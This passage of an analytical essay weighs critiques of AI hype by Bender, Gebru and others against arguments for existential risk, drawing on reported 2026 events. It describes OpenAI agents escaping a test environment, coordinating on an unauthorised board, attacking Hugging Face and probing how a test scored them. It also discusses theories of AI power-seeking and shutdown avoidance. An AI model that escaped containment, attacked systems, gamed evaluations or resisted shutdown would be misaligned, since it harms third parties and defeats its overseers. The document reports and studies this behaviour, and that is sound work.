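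Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is the communicative intent a speaker uses it to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. They argue that a system cannot learn this relation from form alone, however many expressions it is given. Bender (2024) adds that the apparent coherence of a model's text is "in the eye of the beholder".

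The argument covers only systems trained on form alone and leaves open whether other machines could understand language. Some researchers doubt it even for those systems. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which a model could learn from text. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the network predicted moves that fit the altered board.

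The Othello experiment suggests that learning to predict form can produce a model of what lies behind it. But Othello is a tiny world in which a list of moves completely determines the position, while a conversation about a bear leaves out nearly everything about the bear.

### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

"Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Gebru's break with Google, relies on this theory for only one of its main points. The others concern cost, data and bias, and would still be valid even if Bender and Koller were wrong.

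"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate that one especially wasteful training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. Google researchers, including Jeff Dean, later calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high for the procedure as Google had run it. The paper's complaint about fairness does not depend on that number. The paper asked why people in the Maldives, which rising seas may submerge, should suffer from the emissions of English-language models when nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, their language. In The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gebru says that hardly anyone harmed by climate change also benefits from these models.

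The authors argued that a huge collection of web pages is not necessarily diverse. Some people write far more online than others, and engineers then remove more voices when they clean the text. The makers of one widely used collection discarded every page containing any word from a list of about 400 obscenities. Some gay and transgender people use words from that list about themselves, so the filter also removed pages where they talk to one another.

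A model trained on prejudiced text will reproduce those prejudices. The paper added that a model also preserves the attitudes of the period when engineers collected the text. Gebru's example is Black Lives Matter, which changed how people wrote about the police while older models kept producing the earlier language.

The paper's last main point, which gives it its title, is that the meaning in a language model's output is an illusion. The model joins pieces of text according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning", and readers supply the meaning themselves. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his post "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Gebru told The Markup that the translation was too fluent to reveal the error. The paper does not discuss human extinction, and a safety researcher could accept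 all of it.

### Boosters and doomers

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna extended the argument from the models to their sellers. According to Guillaud's *IA, la grande escroquerie* (2025), they regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term that covers no coherent group of technologies and makes buyers think a product resembles a person. They point out that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as AI. Bender and Hanna trace this use of the term to the birth of the field in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*. John McCarthy needed a name for a 1956 workshop on several unrelated kinds of research, and he wanted one that would exclude Norbert Wiener, who led the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

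The book divides the people who talk up AI into "boosters", who promise abundance, and "doomers", who predict catastrophe. According to a review in Eye, the complaint about doomers is that they add to the hype by exaggerating the technology's importance while ignoring the harm it already does. Like Gebru and Torres, Hanna and Bender (2025) treat the two groups in *The Myth of AGI* as believers in the same machine god. They note that Microsoft and OpenAI once privately agreed to define AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

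The critics are right that "AI" is a loose label. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, describes a journalist who tried to live for two days without AI and gave up his email because Gmail uses machine learning to filter spam. Companies benefit when people group spam filters and chatbots with imaginary superintelligences, because the success of spam filters makes superintelligence sound plausible. But the looseness of a word is not evidence about any particular product. One can still ask how dangerous fentanyl is, even though "drug" also covers aspirin.

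*The AI Con* went to press in late 2024 and describes systems that are now obsolete. In the summer of 2026, the critics had to apply their account to much more capable ones.

### "This summer of AI hype"

On 22 September 2026, Gebru and Bender published an essay in MIT Technology Review warning readers not to fall for a summer of AI hype. The Turkish news site Bianet translated it in full. The essay followed a series of announcements and incidents that began in April, when Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos could find software flaws better than most security experts. In July, OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents, and Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a breakthrough in mathematics. Finally, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about superintelligence.

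Gebru and Bender, in *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, see a recurring pattern in which a company makes an announcement and the press repeats its humanlike vocabulary. Experts in the relevant field later investigate and give a less dramatic account, which receives much less coverage. Gebru and Bender say that security specialists blamed the break-ins on OpenAI's failure to follow basic practice. They also argue that phrases such as "rogue models" benefit companies by advertising the software as superhuman and by shifting responsibility from the firm to its product.

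Gebru applied the argument to politics a week later, after President Trump and several technology executives signed voluntary safety standards. She told Democracy Now! that the executives were marketing faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). She called the result regulatory capture, meaning that an industry controls its own regulation.

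### Danger without understanding

A language model can do harm even if Bender is right that it means nothing by what it prints, because the harm depends on where the output goes. By 2026, much of that output went straight to other machines. Developers make an AI agent by letting a language model issue commands, such as one to delete a file or send a message, and feeding the results back to it as more text. The computer carries out these commands whether or not the model means anything by them.

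The usual argument for fearing AI does not require a system that understands its goal. A program can pursue the wrong thing merely by repeatedly choosing whatever raises its score. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by what an essay in Prospect calls number-crunching, and nobody supposes that it knew what a king was. Geoffrey Hinton's warning about AI does not depend on his suspicion that today's systems are aware, which very few cognitive scientists share, according to Prospect.

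The octopus test would be reassuring if a lack of understanding made a system incompetent, as it makes the octopus useless against the bear. Read this way, the test is a prediction about what models trained on text will fail to do, and it has held up poorly. Chatbots now give sensible enough advice about bears, perhaps because people have written so much of it.

A change in training matters more. Companies now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so a program earns a reward if it runs correctly and none if it crashes. Gebru and Bender themselves give this as a reason the industry likes programming and mathematics so much, since it saves paying workers to grade the answers. But a system trained this way has learned from something besides form, as though O could find out whether the catapult fired. Bender can fairly reply that passing a test is different from having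 a communicative intent, and on her definition of meaning she would be right. But her theory then no longer gives us reason to expect the system to be incompetent.

A system's lack of understanding can itself be dangerous, as it was for the man who wrote "good morning". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about language models, fears the same kind of error on a much larger scale. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that governments have begun to use clearly unreliable systems in war, which could escalate a conflict by accident and kill thousands or even millions of people. Someone who accepts Bender's account of meaning has more reason to fear such an accident, because it requires only a machine that produces fluent text and an officer who trusts it.

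### Mathematics and less tidy work

Bender told the public broadcaster KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". Whether that is true depends on the task, but the claim has become hard to defend in mathematics. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test, 50 problems at the level of professional research, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

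The score deserves a little discounting because Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and had to correct the test, and because OpenAI commissioned much of the original test and has had access to many of the questions. But these issues would have to inflate the score greatly to explain the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

Gebru and Bender criticise a different kind of claim, OpenAI's announcement that Astra had solved mathematical problems that had been open for at least ten years. They write that mathematicians were stunned at first but later found the results less new than they had looked, and that some accused the company of plagiarism. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that OpenAI had taken other people's work without proper credit. Hundreds of mathematicians said in a signed statement that the industry has a strong commercial motive to exaggerate,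 and asked politicians to consult experts instead of press releases. Their advice is sound, and it applies equally to a later claim reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An Anthropic mathematician believes that he and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but nobody has verified the proof.

But these complaints are about originality and honesty. FrontierMath problems have known answers, so they measure whether a system can solve hard problems, and a system that passes off copied work as original elsewhere may still be very good at solving them.

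The critics' case is stronger for work that can't be checked automatically. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two papers are a very small sample, the judges had written the human versions, and neither model is as capable as Astra. Still, the result fits what Gebru and Bender say about the industry's preference for problems with checkable answers, since there is no automatic way to check whether a researcher has chosen a worthwhile question and a convincing way to answer it.

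Sceptics have also struggled to keep their lists of AI's failures up to date. In an essay drafted in the summer of 2025, Marcus pointed to models that miscounted letters and broke the rules of chess, and saw no sign that they could compete with human scientists or engineers outside menial work. In early 2026, his *Let's be honest, Generative AI isn't going all that well* cited a finding that AI could do only about 2.5% of jobs in a test of remote work. Companies have since replaced the models tested.

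Karpf, a scholar of political communication, takes a position that has held up better. He grants that AI is real but calls the promised AI future "vaporware", a product that a company advertises but never delivers. An engineer can agree that Astra is remarkably good at mathematics and still doubt that it will end disease, run a government or seize control of one. It is hard to infer from a mathematics exam whether Astra could seize control of a government.

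### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to discover how the test scored them, and less to steal the answers.

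Commentators drew very different conclusions from the incident. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* grants that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence, but calls them well coordinated and persistent. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report and said the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is an impression, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it.

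The Indian Express op-ed *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* calls the agents "pseudo-autonomous bits of code" and argues that words such as "agent", "message" and "message board" make readers imagine humanlike beings with their own thoughts. But the incident is alarming even when described without words that suggest a mind. Hundreds of copies of a program wrote text to a shared store, other copies read it and changed what they did, and together they broke into a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

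Gebru and Bender's charge of negligence is better supported. The blog post *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* faults both companies, OpenAI for lacking adequate protections and Hugging Face for leaving a database vulnerable. It quotes a TechCrunch report that traced the attack to something OpenAI had failed to configure properly. Gebru and Bender complain that OpenAI is not being prosecuted for creating malicious software that hacked another company, and that reporters and legislators instead discuss its models as if they had acted on their own.

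But negligence explains how the agents got out much better than it explains what they did next. If OpenAI had left a spreadsheet program running with the same faulty settings, there would have been no incident to report. Taking the agents' abilities seriously would strengthen the critics' charge of negligence, because a company that knows its software can break into other firms has a greater duty to contain it.

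Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, holds both views. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, argues that the attack exposed a huge blind spot in policy. According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown research centre she directs, her case is that governments concentrate on testing products before release but also need to oversee the advanced systems that companies use internally. Such oversight would make OpenAI answerable for the attack, as Gebru and Bender want, on the grounds that the systems are dangerous.

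The METR report does not weaken the critics' point about responsibility. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* borrows the writer Dan Davies's phrase "accountability sink" for anything that lets people pass the blame along until it disappears, and calls superintelligence the ultimate example. OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and ran it, so "the agents went rogue" is a poor excuse even if it accurately describes what happened on a server.

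### Warnings as advertising

Companies rarely tell customers that their product might kill them. According to the marketing hypothesis, AI companies do so because a machine powerful enough to destroy the world also sounds extremely valuable. On 29 September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* that the company wanted a valuation well above the $852 billion investors had given it in March. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The Argentine site MDZ, in *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, reports Gebru's view that the race towards these share offerings makes the companies careless. She also thinks OpenAI uses advanced mathematics to impress ordinary people, which draws attention from investors and the press.

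Some warnings do read like advertisements. In the post that Common Dreams reported, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. He also wrote that AI could soon become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field. The post is a clear example of Bender's point that boosters and doomers tell the same story.

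OpenAI's conduct that summer is harder to explain as salesmanship, because a company that only wanted to seem dangerous could have issued warnings and kept selling. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it stopped more of this work, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits.

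The newsletter Big Technology argues that warnings about AI in general work against the companies' commercial interests. It says the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations, and frightening the public invites hearings, moratoriums on data centres and forced delays. It concludes that if the warnings are a marketing campaign, they are a massive failure.

This is persuasive but not decisive. OpenAI paused after incidents it had to explain, and a company that fears lawsuits has its own reasons to pause. The Contrarian suggests that a slowdown could even help some firms by giving them time to improve their profits before they sell shares. The report of a $1.4 trillion valuation appeared one day after the news about GPT-6.1, so OpenAI apparently did not expect the delay to deter investors.

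Employees who resign are better evidence of sincerity. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, wrote on X in September that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by 2030. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares in a company heading for the stock market. His former colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can make a good living from podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. If that was Coxon's motive, he was promoting himself at Anthropic's expense, not marketing the company. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were giving the same warning before OpenAI existed.

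The record is thus strong evidence against the claim that the warnings are generally a deliberate sales technique, and even the Contrarian accepts that there are plenty of true believers. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the warnings help sales whatever the speaker intends. Marcus, who wants more work on AI safety, thinks the believers hurt their own cause. He argues that by insisting language models would soon change everything, they gave the companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. Sam Altman seems to agree about the effect, since he wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

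Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Investors may care more about paying customers than about extinction, and the companies would presumably have attracted a good deal of money without any talk of it. Marcus's account of the White House is an inference about what officials were thinking. His argument also leaves safety researchers in an awkward position, because they can't honestly warn about a powerful technology without also telling some people that it is powerful.

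Gebru's charge of regulatory capture fits some of the political response to warnings of extinction, but not all of it. The standards signed at the White House on 29 September were voluntary, as she said, and the companies could easily live with them. But the same warnings also led Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to propose a ban on developing superintelligence, the companies' main project, with research halted until the government had set up a new department for AI. Bender and Hanna (2026) had already devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, to Sanders's interest in the subject, and Gebru and Bender call the bill well-intentioned but misguided. They may be right that it is bad law, but an industry that had captured its regulators would not choose it.

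Bender's complaint about the press coverage is easier to accept. Prospect reports that she objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and it found that reporters treated insiders with awe and put critics in a "sceptics box". Coxon's lost shares show that he meant what he said, but they don't make his forecast more accurate. Big Technology defends the sincerity of such people but calls their percentages guesswork made to look like mathematics. On 9 September, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." rather than asking how anyone had arrived at it.

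## The case for working on existential risk

The case for taking extinction seriously holds even if the risk is far below Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. It also holds without longtermism, because defenders can count only people now alive, although including Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives makes the stakes look larger.

### The argument from present lives

The simplest form of the argument is that companies are building ever more capable systems whose goals nobody can yet reliably set, and that losing control of one could kill people alive today.

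Few people dispute that AI systems are improving, but there is disagreement about how far they can go. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the company's new code (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Yoshua Bengio argued in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation* (2023) that the brain is a very complicated machine, so nothing in principle stops engineers from building one at least as smart. Computers can also share what they learn far faster than people can talk.

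Bengio explained the trouble with giving AI systems goals by comparing them to corporations. Society wants useful goods and services from companies but cannot just order them to behave well, so it lets them pursue profit within the law. Some then find loopholes or get the law changed. An AI system might also follow the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose. Thorstad (2026), who is sceptical of the wider argument, lists small failures of this kind in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One program was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in a setting full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

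In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that AI could become an existential threat. Whatever a system's goal, it will usually achieve it better if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gains resources. It may therefore resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. If it has also become far more capable than people, perhaps by redesigning itself repeatedly, they may be unable to stop it.

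Swoboda and colleagues also describe the danger that people could use AI to make weapons, even if the AI has no harmful goals of its own. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that software for discovering medicines could be repurposed to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. A new pathogen would be worse because it spreads by itself.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone now alive:

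0.01 × 8,000,000,000 people = 80,000,000 expected deaths

That is roughly the death toll of the Second World War. It is an average over two very different outcomes, since there is a 99% chance that nobody dies this way. Whether the danger is worth paying to reduce also depends on how much the money achieves. If one borrows Greaves and MacAskill's guess that a billion dollars would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes, the figures are as follows:

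| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | $125 |
| 1% | 80 million | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | $12,500 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | $1.25 million |

The estimates in the table leave out future people. At 1%, safety work would save lives more cheaply than malaria nets, which cost several thousand dollars per life saved, but at 0.1% a charity would do better to buy nets. Even in the bottom row, though, the cost per life is well below the $10 million or more at which American regulators value preventing a death, so a rich government might reasonably pay for safety research that a charity for the poor should refuse to fund.

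The argument needs the danger to come fairly soon. A 1% risk spread over a century would fall mostly on people not yet born, because nearly everyone now alive will have died of something else by the end of it. Max Tegmark told Democracy Now! that humanity could lose control within a few years or a decade. If the danger is further off, defenders have to count at least some future people.

The argument depends above all on a probability, and the critics reject the estimates they have been given. Bender thinks that nobody is close to building such a machine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (no relation to the Margaret Mitchell whom Google dismissed), called the claim "very unlikely and speculative" in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. But "very unlikely" could still mean one in a thousand, which is 8 million expected deaths. To dismiss the argument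 altogether, a critic has to defend a figure very near zero, and nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate either that figure or Hubinger's 10%.

### Why Hinton and Tegmark put extinction first

After Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, CNN's Jake Tapper asked about his silence when the company forced Gebru out. Hinton replied that her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines outsmarting us and taking over. He stood by this in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). He called the possibility that digital intelligence will replace us as the "apex intelligence" a "more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He also said he had never dealt with Gebru at Google, and had kept quiet about her firing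 because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

Hinton has weighed the risk from AI against climate change as well as bias. He told Reuters that he wouldn't like to devalue climate change, but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (Fortune, 2023). His reason, given in an MIT Sloan article, is that a smart machine will soon work out that control is "a very good subgoal", because more control makes almost any other goal easier to reach. A critic could point out that climate change and biased software both do most harm to people with little power, so both comparisons give lower priority to harms that fall on the same people.

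Tegmark was answering the suggestion that talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way. Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League had just described false arrests in Detroit after facial recognition misidentified people. Tegmark said he strongly supported everything she had said, but compared her complaint to asking doctors to stop preventing cancer because it distracts from preventing strokes. He then said that other issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is dead, and immediately added an appeal to "tackle all the issues".

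*Whose Safety?* quotes both men as evidence that AI safety does not regard racism as catastrophic enough to address. It leaves out Hinton's words about urgency and Tegmark's appeal, which makes both men sound more dismissive than they were. But the critics find the men's ranking of the dangers revealing, and the omitted words don't change that ranking. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until Elon Musk bought the company, told Rolling Stone that people with these fears "don't often suffer structural inequality" because they are wealthy, white or male enough to escape it. She said this is why they think the biggest problem in the world is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon.

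Petty complained on Democracy Now! that Gebru, Buolamwini and other women had warned about AI for years while the mostly white men now raising the alarm paid no attention. Bengio, also on the programme, called this false. He had worked on a declaration on responsible AI that dealt largely with social injustice, and had pressed for a leading AI conference to meet in Africa. Hinton has a weaker defence, because he said nothing in public when a colleague warned about language models in 2020 and lost her job. His silence is fair evidence about whose warnings senior researchers listened to then, but it has no bearing on whether his own warning is correct.

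Hinton and Tegmark are mainly comparing how bad the outcomes would be, and they are surely right about that. But deciding what to work on also requires judging how likely each harm is and how much the work would help. Biased software certainly exists, and researchers know several ways to reduce the bias, so someone could agree with everything Hinton told Rolling Stone and still spend the next million dollars on Petty's cause.

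### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that "capability development" will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow this work.

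An early version of the letter carried 1,171 names, and more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; Anca Dragan, who runs safety and alignment at Google DeepMind; and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter in statements to CNN, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The signatories asked for a way to slow every company at once, in case the world ever needs it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the headline overstates their request. They explained that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

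The letter never mentions extinction or future generations. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, wanted it to be more explicit about existential risk, but thought that this omission had allowed people to sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. The signatories' comments support his view. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking.

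The letter is good evidence that worry about losing control has spread well beyond philosophers and longtermist charities to people who build the systems. It offers little support for any particular estimate of the chance of extinction. The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of the companies' staff agree, since Google and Meta employ many thousands of engineers. Critics may also point out that the signatories kept building AI systems after asking the government for restraints on AI.

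### How low the bar should be

If nobody can measure the probability, people have to decide how much evidence to demand before they act. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has a stake in the question. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such talk fearmongering.

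His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected angrily, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000 launches, while engineers put it at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was close. People who knew the machine well had disagreed by a factor of a thousand, and somebody had to decide whether to launch without knowing who was right.

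Price therefore argues that someone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction needs a far stronger case than someone who wants to investigate it. Similarly, a hospital admits many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

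An obvious objection is that anyone could demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny, and that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. This distinguishes them from the mugger, who has no expertise, but it doesn't answer Bender, who thinks the experts' probabilities are themselves part of the hype.

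Price's rules also support the critics more than he mentions. He says institutions should listen to experts with unwelcome news, and should be wary when people with competing interests attack those experts. Google's treatment of Gebru looks rather like Thiokol's treatment of its engineers, though far fewer lives were at stake. Price wants one community to study both the immediate and distant risks of AI, and calls the quarrel between the camps unnecessary.

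### Human failings and off switches

Some sceptics accept that AI could become very dangerous but deny that anyone needs to study how machines might take over. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two of the sceptics' arguments and find both inadequate. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI endangers humanity only when people are careless, greedy or malicious. Society has good reason to restrain such people anyway, so it can reduce the risk without devoting many resources to speculation about superintelligence. Gebru and Bender's view of the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI had neglected basic security, fits this argument. Swoboda and colleagues answer that one may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also point out that if every mistake with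 a machine counts as human frailty, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. And people may be unable to overcome their failings in time. Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, disagree so widely about the risk that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

The other argument is that humanity will have several chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in Noema in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen, until somebody had automated the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, said in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried.

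Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could copy itself elsewhere, hack what it needed and persuade people to help. But this follows almost directly from their definition of superintelligence, taken from Bostrom, as an intellect that greatly outperforms people at almost everything, including planning and persuasion. The reply applies much less to a system that is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at running a power station.

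Swoboda and colleagues are more persuasive when they doubt that people would stop before building a dangerous system. People would have to recognise the danger before finishing the system and then agree not to finish it, and no leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that companies are slightly more capable of restraint than Swoboda and colleagues feared, though OpenAI paused only after the attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* comes close to conceding their point about agreement, because its signatories say that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field.

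### A sceptical case without the social premises

David Thorstad, who disputed Bostrom's arithmetic about future lives, has also challenged the argument that giving an AI a badly set goal leads to the end of human control. He starts with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, but that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. He argues that some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe.

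The step about seeking power relies on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. It is the idea behind Hinton's "very good subgoal". Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Goal realisation: certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
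- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for AI catastrophe needs to show that AI systems would pursue power even when doing so would be catastrophic for humans, and most of its defenders argue for something weaker.

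One defence is that training will produce agents with badly wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that goals often go slightly wrong, but notes that the best examples come from very simple programs, like those with the tomatoes and the keys. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

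Another defence is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of an agent in a given position, or state, s as:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best plan available from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the future. Power in this sense is roughly how well an agent can expect to do from s. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a precise sense, states that leave more options open have at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards.

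A toy case shows why an agent might avoid shutdown. Suppose it can either shut itself down for good or enter a room with two places and settle in whichever it likes. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them and a place in the room does in the other four, so a patient agent would avoid shutdown in two-thirds of cases. With 99 places, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of cases. Turner and colleagues went on to conjecture that such agents tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

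Thorstad replies that wanting to stay switched on is far from wanting to rule the world. He also thinks counting options proves too much. He imagines replacing the off switch with a "Dreamland" of three connected states, where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. In the toy case, Dreamland contains the best outcome three times out of five, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. Either Dreamland gives engineers an easy remedy, or a clever agent would see that it amounts to being switched off, in which case the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do.

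Thorstad's deeper objection is that the theorem treats every assignment of rewards alike, whereas training makes some more likely than others. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If he valued those two actions the other way round, he would rob her, but it does not follow that he might easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of harmful combinations without making him any more dangerous.

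In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while OpenAI was testing them, which counts against part of this. What a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence about what an agent does when it has a score to raise. Nolan reported that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, whereas METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Either aim looks like goal pursuit in Thorstad's sense, though it falls far short of the catastrophic kind. Thorstad also disputes a stronger claim than the argument from present lives requires. He denies that anyone has shown that a wide range of agents would be likely to seize control, and a reader could agree and still put the chance that one of them does at 1%.

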